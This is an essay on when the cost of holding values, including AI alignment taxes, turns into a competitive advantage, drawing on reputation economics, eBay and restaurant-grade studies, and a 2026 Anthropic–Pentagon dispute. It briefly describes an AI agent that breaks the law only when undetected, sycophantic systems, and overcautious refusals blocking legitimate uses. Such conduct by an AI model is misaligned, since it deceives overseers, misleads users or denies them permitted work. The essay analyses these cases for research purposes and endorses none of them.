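# How customers, insurers, regulators and partners can turn the cost of values into a competitive advantage

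## How a cost of having values can become an advantage

Values often put companies, people and AI systems at a disadvantage, but they can become an advantage when enough customers, insurers, regulators and business partners prefer competitors who hold them. For example, an honest seller loses the sale that a lie would have closed, and a cautious manufacturer spends money on tests that a careless one skips. A familiar argument in economics, evolutionary biology and AI safety holds that competition removes such traits, because whoever drops them has more resources to grow, but a preference for honest or cautious competitors can reverse that effect.

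The *value overhead* is the extra money a competitor spends, and the speed or business it loses, because it holds to certain values. For an AI system, this is usually called the *alignment tax*, meaning what the system's *developer* (the company that builds it) spends or loses to make it behave as intended. The tax is negative if that work makes the system more useful or increases sales. A *carrier* is a competitor (a firm, an AI system or a person) with the trait that creates the overhead. A *selecting party* is anyone whose choice decides which competitors grow.

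### The case that competition removes values

Suppose two firms start at equal size, and one spends money on being scrupulous while the other reinvests it. If the scrupulous firm shrinks by 3% relative to its rival in each round of competition (an invented figure), it is half the rival's size after 23 rounds and has less than 5% of their combined sales after 100. This can happen without anyone being wicked or even noticing, because a small cost compounds over many rounds. Imitation speeds up the process, since other firms will copy whichever of the two is growing.

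Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the argument to AI in Darwinian terms. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three, since developers build different designs, base new versions on old ones and copy what succeeds. Hendrycks then compares agents by their side-constraints, the rules that limit how an agent may pursue its goal. An agent with the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent may behave identically almost all the time, but it will break the law in the rare case where it can profit from doing so undetected. Hendrycks argues that the goodwill of individual developers therefore does little, because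 if some build considerate systems, others will build less considerate ones and outcompete them.

Hendrycks's historical evidence is a trend in AI design toward systems that are much harder to understand. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, ran on explicit rules that engineers could inspect. The deep learning systems that displaced such programs work out their own methods from data. He grants that some economic incentives for safety exist, but thinks the desire for performance has outweighed them. The trend is real, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The older methods could not match the new ones in versatility, so the trend doesn't show how much buyers would pay for transparency if they had to give up only a little performance.

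The worry applies to the people and institutions that use AI systems as well as to the design of those systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes new competitive pressures that could select for the least morally conscientious actors.

### What the argument leaves out

In a market, products spread when customers choose them. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this. They accept that AI development satisfies Lewontin's conditions, but point out that the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding also satisfies them, yet it has produced the opposite of selfishness, because breeders have favoured meek and obedient dogs for many generations and people often kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. AI systems are so far in a similar position, because humans decide which ones to develop, approve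 and release, and consumer preferences supply most of the selective pressure in the market.

Hendrycks's own paper uses web browsers to show that evolution happens outside biology. Internet Explorer lost its dominance after it got a reputation for being slow, unstable and vulnerable to security threats. Competition worked against an unsafe product because users could tell the difference and could switch to another browser.

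The people who choose don't necessarily want anything good. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army may select AI systems for lethality, which is why Boudry and Friederich warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also describes selection by users, and predicts that it will produce sycophantic systems, which please their users and confirm them in unrealistic beliefs.

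Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They object to the domestication analogy because many others shape an AI system after its developer has finished with it. Platforms may select for engagement, attackers for offensive capability, and markets for speed of release. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders, as countless farmers and dog owners were. He seems right that this isn't blind evolution, but his reply implies that the direction of selection depends on what all those breeders want, and he allows that some of them will breed for harm.

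Hendrycks's looser agent breaks the law only when nobody will find out. If customers, insurers, regulators and partners react only to the misdeeds they catch, this agent does at least as well as the strict one, provided that it judges its chances correctly. It gets the same rewards, plus the occasional illicit profit. But it won't always judge correctly, and a single exposure may lose it more than many small breaches bring in. Customers and the others may also learn from inspections, long records or the way a company governs itself which agents wouldn't cheat even unobserved, and deal only with those. The case for values as a competitive advantage needs either costly exposure or this kind of recognition to happen fairly often.

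### Three ways for the cost to change sign

A value can earn back its cost in three ways. It can make the product work better, which helps sales even if buyers can't see the value or don't care about it. Others can prefer to deal with those who hold the value and give them more business or better terms, but only if they can tell who holds it. Or an enforcer with the power to catch and punish competitors who lack the value can penalise them through fines, lawsuits or exclusion, so that those who hold it keep money their rivals lose.

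Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the cost of alignment into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the same model. A *development tax* is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release. For InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Leike roughly guessed that the development tax was 5–20% of the cost of GPT-3. The delay was about nine months at first, and he estimated three months once OpenAI could reuse data and code.

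*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) gives a simple formula for the performance tax, which it calls the alignment tax: the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. A negative number means the score improved. Leike preferred to measure how much extra computing power the aligned model needs per answer to match the unaligned model, which converts more easily into money. If the aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

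Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who buy access to a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers. His example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions at launch and were more widely adopted. Leike notes that this is only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways. He thought a tax of ten or even a hundred times might be bearable for AI systems doing alignment research inside a laboratory, where no customers are comparing prices.

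The same essay contains the best early example of a negative tax. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, which was trained to do what users intend, to models of similar size without that training. In human evaluations, raters on average preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, although GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. A raw language model continues text whether or not the result helps the user, so this training makes it both better behaved and much easier to sell.

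By 2024 some people in the alignment community were generalising from cases like this to argue for a *negative alignment tax*. They said researchers should look for techniques that make a system both safer and more capable, because even a developer with no interest in safety would have to adopt them to keep up. Their main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. A related term, *alignment windfall*, means an investment that a company expects both to help align future, more powerful AI and to improve its own finances within about a year. A tool for researchers whose reputations depend on its output would be an example, because these customers pay for accuracy and a visible chain of reasoning. Companies can only pursue the windfalls they know about,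 so outsiders have a reason to find and publicise them.

An obvious objection is that this relabels capability as alignment. A model that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so when it comes to following instructions, capability and alignment are nearly the same thing and should rise together. InstructGPT-style training teaches at least two lessons, answering requests well and declining dangerous ones. Customers pay for the first, but it is much less clear whether they pay for the second. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* notes that the preference figures leave out content restrictions, which may carry a positive tax of their own. If a rival can train a model to answer well without training it to decline dangerous requests, competition will still remove the part that most people mean by "safety".

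This objection mostly succeeds against the method as a whole, but it is weaker where the method's parts can't be separated. If supervising each step of a model's reasoning improved its answers and also made its misconduct easier to spot, a developer could not get one benefit without the other. A small tax also helps, even if it isn't negative. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic data to a model's ordinary training mix to improve its later behaviour, reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also observes that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are simple to implement and reduce performance little. But even a small positive tax matters over many rounds, as the two-firm example shows. Where part of a value does nothing for the product, somebody has to reward the firms that carry it or punish those that don't.

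### The sign condition

How much reward is enough? One line of algebra gives the answer. It is a simplification for the sake of exposition and comes from no published model:

net advantage = a(d·w − k·l) − c

Here c is the value overhead per round of competition, as a fraction of revenue. A share d of demand rewards the trait, and w is the extra revenue, also as a fraction, that a recognised carrier gets from that share. A share k penalises the trait, and l is the fraction that a recognised carrier loses there. The people in k might be customers who want help with a deception or who have met too many needless refusals. A fine on non-carriers is included in w, since the expression compares a carrier with its rivals. The *sign condition* is that the whole expression is greater than zero.

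The remaining letter, a, is *detection accuracy*, the rate at which selecting parties recognise carriers minus the rate at which they mistake non-carriers for carriers. The second rate is subtracted because an impostor collects the same reward as a genuine carrier. If buyers recognise 80% of carriers and mistake 10% of non-carriers for carriers, a is 0.7. If the second rate rises to 40%, a drops to 0.4, even though the carriers have not changed their behaviour.

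As an invented example, if the overhead is 3% and buyers who make up 30% of demand reward the trait with 20% more revenue, then d·w is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

| Invented case | a | d·w | k·l | c | Net advantage | Carrier's size relative to its rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts to the trait | any | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | −0.03 | halves in about 23 rounds |
| Good recognition | 0.7 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.03 | +0.012 | doubles in about 58 rounds |
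| Better impostors | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.03 | −0.006 | halves in about 115 rounds |
| Good recognition, some buyers averse | 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.015 | 0.03 | +0.0015 | doubles in about 462 rounds |

In the last row, averse buyers who make up 5% of demand take 30% of their business away from recognised carriers (k = 0.05, l = 0.3), which removes nearly all of the advantage. Break-even accuracy is c divided by (d·w − k·l), which is 0.5 without the averse buyers and about 0.67 with them. If k·l is larger than d·w, the carrier cannot break even at any accuracy. Better detection then increases its losses, so a firm with values does best to keep quiet about them.

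The line is a considerable simplification. It assumes that buyers who like the trait and buyers who dislike it are equally good at spotting it, which may not be true. Some cases could also be counted twice. If the users who left DALL·E 2 did so because of its restrictions, they could count as lost business in c or as averse demand in k·l. Finally, c varies between developers. Leike observed that most of the development tax doesn't depend on the size of the model, so the same work is a smaller burden for a large developer than for a small one.

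### An early statement for AI

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that outsiders can make safety profitable, before there was much of a market for general-purpose AI. They began with the costs. Responsible development takes money for data, testing and research, and it may mean losing the advantage of being first. It can also mean a weaker product, such as a self-driving car with a limit on its speed, or a lost line of business, such as a facial recognition system that a company declines to build because of its effect on civil liberties.

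They contrast these with three incentives familiar from research on product safety. Customers who know how safe a product is will refuse a dangerous one or pay less for it, and a company that sells it anyway damages its reputation. Liability law makes the company pay for harm. Regulation sets minimum standards. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time should therefore see safety as in its own interest. They think this is also the most plausible explanation for why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they gain a lot from getting to market early. Law, regulation and customers have already moved most of the cost of failure onto the firm.

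Askell and colleagues were more pessimistic about AI. They thought the same incentives existed but appeared weaker, for reasons that fit the terms of the sign condition fairly well. Customers cannot inspect a neural network any more than passengers can inspect aviation software, and developers and regulators also have trouble measuring its risks, which lowers *a*. Many harms fall on people who never bought the product, which keeps *d* low. Regulation is hard to write for a technology that few officials understand, and companies can relocate. A sudden leap in capability might also be worth far more to the company that makes it than the business it would lose by displeasing customers, and compensation for a catastrophe could exceed anything a company or its insurer could pay. They concluded that developers might have to cooperate to avoid a race that most of them don't want. Their pessimism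 assumes that being first is an advantage, which they flag as uncertain because later entrants do better in some industries.

Hadfield has since emphasized the state more. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman argue that markets have a role but need a public framework first. Insurers, for instance, cannot price AI risk until the law establishes who is liable. Later writers have taken up both sides of the 2019 paper. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) restates the race to the bottom, in which one company cuts its safety spending and the others follow to avoid falling behind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same race but adds that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

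### What moves the terms

Detection is hardest for a *credence quality*, one that the buyer cannot judge even after using the product. An example is whether an AI system would behave well in a situation that has not yet come up. When buyers eventually learn the quality of what they bought, repeat business can keep sellers honest through a *reputation premium*, a margin above cost large enough to make honesty worthwhile.

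The share of demand that rewards a trait depends on who bears the consequences. An *externality* is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction, and a buyer who escapes the harm has little selfish reason to pay to prevent it. Game theorists have formally modelled races in which speed wins the market. These races raise c by making every week of testing more expensive. *Partner choice*, however, is selection that works because agents can choose whom they cooperate with and leave bad partners. It can reward a trustworthy agent even where no customer pays extra for trustworthiness, because others let the agent into joint projects from which they would otherwise exclude it.

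All of these quantities can also change as the trait spreads, which the one-line formula leaves out. *Frequency dependence* means that a trait's advantage changes with the share of competitors that have it. It is negative if the advantage shrinks as the trait spreads, as when the only trustworthy supplier in a trade can charge extra but the tenth cannot. It is positive if the advantage grows, for instance because buyers start to insist on a trait after seeing it in several suppliers, or because carriers find more carriers to deal with. In the negative case, carriers and non-carriers may settle into a lasting mixture. In the positive case, the share of competitors with the trait has to pass some threshold before the trait gives any net advantage, and the first to adopt it may run at a loss for a long time.

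## Reputation and the price premium for quality buyers cannot inspect

Buyers who prefer honest sellers can't reward them without some way to tell who is honest. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) showed that a market with this problem can shrink to nothing even when every sale would benefit both sides. In his example, the owner of a used car knows whether it is a bad one (a "lemon" in American slang), and the buyer doesn't.

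In a dollar version of his model, owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $2,000, spread evenly, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does, so every car should be sold. But buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars below $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. At $750, the owners of the better remaining cars won't sell, and the rest are worth an average of about $560 to buyers. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold. If buyers could see the quality of each car, the average sale would create $500 of value.

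Akerlof concluded that dishonesty costs far more than cheats take from their customers, because it also drives out honest business. When buyers cannot inspect quality, a seller who improves it mostly raises the average quality they expect from everyone, so the benefit goes to the whole group. In the sign condition, this is the case where detection accuracy, a, is zero, and the honest seller bears the overhead and gets nothing back.

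### Why honesty needs a margin

Most sellers hope to sell again, so buyers can punish a cheat by not coming back. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when this threat is enough to keep sellers honest. They assumed that courts enforce no contracts and that managers care only about money. They also assumed that a customer who gets a bad product tells every other customer at no cost, and that nobody then trusts the firm's promises of quality again.

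Even if news of cheating reaches every customer, firms cheat when competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production. A firm that earns nothing above its costs loses nothing when its customers leave, so it may as well take the quick profit. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality they can't check, so the better product disappears.

The solution is a price above cost, which gives the seller something to lose. The idea is at least as old as Adam Smith, whom Klein and Leffler quote. He thought goldsmiths and jewellers earned high wages because people trusted them with precious materials.

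A short calculation gives the size of this reputation premium. Let p be the price of a careful product, c_H the cost of making it, and c_L the cost of making a careless one that looks the same when sold. The seller makes one sale per period, and the interest rate per period is i.

An honest seller earns p − c_H in each period. If this income starts next period and continues forever, it is worth (p − c_H)/i today, because that sum would earn the same amount in interest. Cheating once saves c_H − c_L immediately. If q is the chance that buyers find out, and they then leave for good, the seller should expect to lose q(p − c_H)/i. Honesty pays if this loss is at least as large as the saving, which means:

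p − c_H ≥ i(c_H − c_L)/q

Suppose carelessness saves a seller 10 and the interest rate is 5%. A premium of 0.5 is enough if buyers always find out, but it has to be 10, the full amount saved, if they find out one time in twenty. The same premium also deters a seller who plans to cheat until he is caught, because he faces the same choice again after each undetected fraud.

Like Hendrycks's looser agent, the seller in this model breaks a rule whenever he would profit from it. The premium removes that profit. A seller who would be honest anyway could accept a lower price, but she can't prove this, so she charges the same price and earns the same profit. Reputation can therefore protect honest conduct from competition without giving sellers who value honesty any advantage over those who merely find it profitable.

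### Who ends up with the premium

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, explained why the premium can survive competition, even though a price above cost usually attracts rivals who undercut it. He derived the same premium in a model where buyers pay newcomers only the price of the lowest-quality product, since newcomers have no record. A newcomer who makes the careful product therefore loses c_H − c_L on the first sale and recovers it gradually. In the example, the newcomer loses 10, and the premium of 0.5 per period is 5% interest on that loss.

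This limits what "competitive advantage" can mean. An established honest firm has a reputation that a rival would have to spend money to match, but it also paid to build that reputation, and over its whole life it earns only a normal return. Klein and Leffler describe another way competition can use up the premium, in which firms spend it on advertising and other investments that would be worthless if their customers left. This spending also shows buyers that the firms have a lot to lose.

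The newcomer's loss also deters a cheat from reopening under another name. Cheating saves him 10 today, but next period he loses 10 on his first sale under the new name and misses the premium of 0.5. At 5% interest, 10.5 a period from now is worth 10 today, so he gains nothing. Without that initial loss, he could keep cheating and reopening, and no premium would deter him. Klein and Leffler avoid the problem by assuming that a cheat cannot return to the industry under a new name.

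Buyers can reward quality with more business as well as higher prices. In *Reputation and Product Quality*, Rogerson (1983) studied markets where buyers judge quality imperfectly even after using the product. Better firms in these markets end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. For a product with high fixed costs, more customers at an ordinary price may be worth as much as a higher price.

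### When the premium becomes too large

A small change in circumstances can make the premium much larger. In the cases below, the interest rate is always 5% and the saving is 10 except in the last row. The right-hand column shows the difference in price between the careful and the careless product, which is the premium plus the saving.

| Case | Premium needed | Extra price for the careful product |
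|---|---|---|
| Buyers always find out by the next period | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Buyers always find out, but only after ten periods | 6.3 | 16.3 |
| Buyers find out one time in twenty | 10 | 20 |
| Buyers find out one time in a thousand | 500 | 510 |
| Buyers always find out, but the seller has a 20% chance of leaving the market each period | 3.1 | 13.1 |
| Buyers find out one time in twenty, and the seller has a 20% chance of leaving | 62.5 | 72.5 |
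| Buyers find out one time in twenty, but a legal minimum cuts the saving to 4 | 4 | 8 |

The longer buyers take to detect poor quality, the more a seller gains by cheating. If they take ten periods, he collects the saving ten times, and the loss of his customers is still ten periods away when he decides to start. A firm that may soon go bankrupt or be sold also has more reason to cheat, because it puts less value on later profits. A seller who knows which sale will be his last has no reason to be honest in that sale.

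Buyers also have to want the careful product at the higher price. If it costs 10 more to make and is worth 15 more to them, they will buy it when cheating is always detected, but not when it is detected one time in twenty, because they would then have to pay 20 more. Shapiro shows that as detection gets worse, some buyers switch to lower quality and others leave the market. A minimum standard helps buyers who want high quality, because cheating saves less when the law forbids the worst products. It hurts buyers who would have preferred a cheaper, worse product.

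*Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) concludes more generally that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a lag. Sellers who choose their quality once and for all set it lower than they would if buyers had full information.

How quickly buyers learn depends on the kind of quality. The colour of a shirt is what economists call a search quality, because buyers can check it before they pay. Whether the colour survives washing is an experience quality, which they learn by using the shirt. Whether the factory treated its workers decently is a credence quality, because they can never learn this by wearing it. Repeat business works well for experience qualities. For a pure credence quality, q is zero and no premium is large enough, so buyers need information from somebody else, which ethical labels try to provide.

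Many safety features lie between experience and credence attributes. Shapiro cites them as an example of attributes that are hard to detect even after purchase. A car with a weak door behaves like any other car until it crashes, and even then the driver may not know that the door was to blame. The chance q that buyers catch the manufacturer is roughly the chance of a failure multiplied by the chance that someone traces it to the right cause. If one careless product in a hundred fails visibly and people trace half of those failures, q is only 0.005.

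### What a good name was worth on eBay

The online auction site eBay is a good place to test the theory, because buyers pay strangers before they see the goods. After each sale, buyer and seller can rate each other, and at the time of the experiment eBay showed a seller's positive ratings minus the negative ones next to every item. For *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) recruited a dealer in old postcards who had a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He made up pairs of similar lots and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name. He sold the other under one of seven new names with no history, and gave the same service under every name.

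Over twelve weeks the team collected 198 usable pairs. They sold 63% of the lots listed under the established name and 56% of those listed under the new names. Taking unsold lots into account, they estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established name, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044 on a one-sided test), and the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to almost 19%.

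Some of the 8.1% premium may come from loyal customers. People who had previously left the dealer feedback accounted for 24% of the bidding on lots sold under his established name and 11% on those sold under the new ones, counting each bidder once per lot. Klein and Leffler's mechanism works either way, since a seller who cheats could lose his old customers as well as his public score. But we can't tell from the experiment how much strangers would pay for the score alone.

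The 8.1% price difference may be enough to keep a dealer honest. If he takes $15, sends nothing and has to start again under a new name, a discount of $1.20 per sale wipes out his gain after thirteen sales. The postcard dealer lists dozens of items a week, so he would reach that point quickly. The discount also persisted after the new names had collected a few positive ratings. Shapiro's newcomers pay for their reputations in roughly the same way.

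The argument is weakest in assuming that a dealer who commits fraud loses his reputation. In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues gave some of the new names one or two negative ratings and compared them with unblemished new names on 35 more pairs of lots. The blemished names sold 14 lots and the unblemished ones 16, with no clear difference in price. With so few sales, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, buyers had good reason to care about a seller's past ratings. In earlier eBay data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 2.5% of sales went badly if the seller already had one neutral or negative rating, compared with 0.7% if the seller had none.

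The team's best guess was that buyers looked only at the overall score and never clicked through to the details. They cite research in which the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003. Of the fifteen earlier studies they reviewed, most found that positive ratings help, but three did not. A good record does seem to earn sellers money on eBay, but nobody has shown that it earns enough to make cheating unprofitable. Buyers can also easily overlook a warning that is one click away.

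### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant hygiene is much closer to a credence quality than the condition of a postcard is. Diners can't see the kitchen, and someone who falls ill may not know which meal caused it. Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without making them show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and a month later the county voted to make restaurants display their grades in the window, starting in January 1998.

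Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined the inspection results with confidential tax records of revenue for 13,544 restaurants. Before the grade cards, when inspectors knew which kitchens were clean but customers didn't, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene score. With the cards, restaurants with an A took in about 5% more revenue than they would have with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%.

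Some cities in the county were slow to adopt the rule, so restaurants there got the same cards but could choose whether to display them. Jin and Leslie found that hygiene improved almost as much under this voluntary system. A standard format might be enough, because clean restaurants will show their grades and customers will suspect the others. But as Jin and Leslie point out, the restaurants might also have expected the rule to reach them soon.

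Higher scores could reflect more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions. Admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%, more than they could explain by customers moving to cleaner restaurants. This became the study's best-known result, but it is now in serious doubt. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that it did not hold up with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began. Illness then fell sharply across Southern California, and the same tests found the same apparent effect in counties that hadn't changed their grading.

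Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion in a reply, which still found a fall in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But the fall was pronounced only relative to the centre and north of the state, and was statistically insignificant relative to the rest of the south. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) asked in the title of their response whether grading in Los Angeles had immediately reduced foodborne illness by 20% across all of Southern California. Grading would need to have had some such effect for the original estimate to hold, because the neighbouring counties improved as well. The end of the outbreak seems a much simpler explanation for the improvement across the region.

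Other studies don't settle the matter. *Impact of restaurant hygiene grade cards on foodborne-disease hospitalizations in Los Angeles County* reports a 13.1% fall in hospitalizations in 1998, but it also uses the rest of California for comparison, so the outbreak could have distorted its result too. In New York City, which introduced letter grades later, Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg found that salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state (Food Safety News, 2018, *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City*). This is encouraging, though other changes in the city could have contributed.

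The critics also didn't prove that grades have no effect on health. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, and Ho and colleagues say that designs which properly guard against false positives can't detect even quite large effects. Their objections concern illness, but the revenue finding matters more to whether customers reward a hidden quality. It suggests that they do when a reliable source gives them the information, though it is unclear whether they got safer food in return.

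### What carries over to AI systems

Some qualities of AI systems are ordinary experience qualities. A customer soon notices if a system ignores instructions, writes code that doesn't run or refuses harmless requests. People use these systems often, so q is high and the period between purchases is short. A small margin, or the prospect of keeping the customer, should be enough to make developers care about these qualities.

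The worst failures are rare, so deterring them takes a larger premium. Suppose a developer skimps on testing for dangerous behaviour, and this leads to an exposed failure once in twenty years on average. With a yearly interest rate of 5%, the premium has to equal everything the developer saves. If the failure would come once in a century, the premium has to be five times the saving. More frequent purchases don't lower the premium relative to the saving, because billing by the month rather than the year divides both the interest rate and the chance of exposure per billing period by about twelve. In the continuous-time version of Shapiro's model, too, only the ratio between the interest rate and the speed at which buyers learn matters.

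Somebody must also trace the failure to the right company. A customer may use an AI system inside another firm's product without knowing who developed it. An accident may involve the model, the software around it and the person who gave it instructions, and the companies can blame each other. If the public cannot tell who was at fault, it may lose trust in all of them. Klein and Leffler note that quality declines when buyers can't identify the producer, because one firm's bad product then reduces the whole industry's future sales. A careful developer would lose sales because of its rivals' failures and share the benefit of its own care with them, much like the good sellers in Akerlof's market.

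The condition for honesty doesn't include the amount of harm. The seller compares what he saves by cheating with the profit he would lose, and he can't lose more than all of his future profit. A disaster that kills thousands of people deters him no more than a scandal that drives away the same customers, unless it brings other penalties. If a developer also thinks that the next few years will decide who dominates the industry, it will put little weight on later profits, which has the same effect in the calculation as a very high interest rate. Askell and colleagues raise this worry about sudden leaps in capability.

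Some features of the AI industry make the premium easier to pay. A large developer spreads its development tax over many customers, so it saves little per customer by cheating. A developer with several products may also have more to lose. Rasmusen (2012) extends Klein and Leffler's model to show that a firm can use its reputation in one market to vouch for its product in another, but only if it has a monopoly on at least one product. A new version of a model may behave differently from the old one, but the developer's name stays the same, so the developer still has an incentive to protect it.

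However, both Shapiro's model and Klein and Leffler's assume that sellers know the quality of what they sell, and Askell and colleagues doubted that this holds for AI. A developer that can't measure its own system's risks can promise to work on safety, but it can't promise that the system will be safe. Even a developer that keeps this promise may have an accident and lose its customers, while a careless one may go years without an accident. Buyers who look only at the accident record will therefore reward luck as well as care.

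Waiting for accidents is therefore a poor way to learn which developers are careful. Outsiders could raise q by investigating smaller incidents and naming the developer responsible. They could also publish comparable test results where customers will see them, as Los Angeles did with its restaurant grade cards (later sections discuss audits and certificates, which have their own problems). Restaurant inspectors could look at the kitchen directly, but AI testers have the harder task of judging how a system would behave in situations they may not have thought of.

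## What AI customers have rewarded and punished

In 2026 two groups of customers reacted in opposite ways to the values of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) cut off the company because it would not drop two limits on how customers may use Claude. The next day, Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States.

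This is close to a natural experiment, an event that changes one thing so suddenly that outsiders can see its effect. Most other evidence about AI customers is harder to interpret, because a developer's values, prices and technical abilities tend to change together.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth issued a formal order on 3 March, calling the use of Claude in Pentagon systems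 a "significant supply chain risk". His department then gave itself 180 days to remove all Anthropic products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

A buyer may dislike such limits even if it never plans to cross them. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion in one of the court cases, thought the Pentagon had reason to worry that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered necessary and covered by the contract (Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the passage). To a military buyer, a supplier with firm values might refuse at a critical moment. In the sign condition, the Pentagon belongs to k, the share of demand that penalises the trait. It could easily recognise the trait because Anthropic had told it about the limits.

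However, the limits don't seem to have been the Pentagon's only objection. Within hours of dropping Anthropic, it made a deal with OpenAI, and according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, it agreed to red lines similar to Anthropic's. Perhaps it trusted OpenAI to enforce them more flexibly, or wanted to punish a supplier that had defied it in public. Buyers may care as much about how a company holds to a value as about the value itself.

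Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. On 27 August a federal court in the Northern District of California set aside the designation under the first statute, which defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The judge found that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith doesn't fit that definition. According to the Associated Press, she also found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI.

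On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. The statute covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that Anthropic does so by training Claude to decline certain tasks, whatever its motive. The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

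The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to other values, since every major developer trains its models to decline some requests. A safeguard alone isn't grounds for exclusion, because Hegseth also had to find that removing Claude was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. But developers that sell to the US government now know that a court may treat a value they train into a model as manipulation of the product, even if they have told the buyer about it.

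### How consumers reacted

Claude reached first place in US app downloads on Saturday 28 February, the day after Trump's announcement. The model was no better at writing or programming than on Friday, so product improvements can't explain the jump.

Publicity explains some of Anthropic's rise in popularity. Trump had called the company a "Radical Left AI company", and plenty of people will try an app because the president has attacked it. But publicity for Claude doesn't explain why people deleted OpenAI's ChatGPT. Semafor's *Anthropic’s popularity surges amid Pentagon rift* (2026) describes a surge of uninstalls after OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon.

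Reports put the increase in uninstalls at about 200% or 295%. Both figures measure the rise in the rate of uninstalling, not the share of users who left, and they depend on the earlier period used for comparison. If one user in a thousand deletes the app on an ordinary day (an invented figure), a 295% increase means about four in a thousand do. A company would notice several weeks at that rate, but a single weekend would hardly change its number of users. ChatGPT was still right behind Claude in the download charts.

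Party politics may explain more of the reaction than the two limits do. Axios found people on social media justifying their move by citing a $25 million donation from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political committee. An Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers, and a Reddit post urging people to cancel ChatGPT got 30,000 upvotes. Some of these people would probably have supported any company that Trump attacked. A developer can't count on that support the next time it refuses a customer, especially one its users like.

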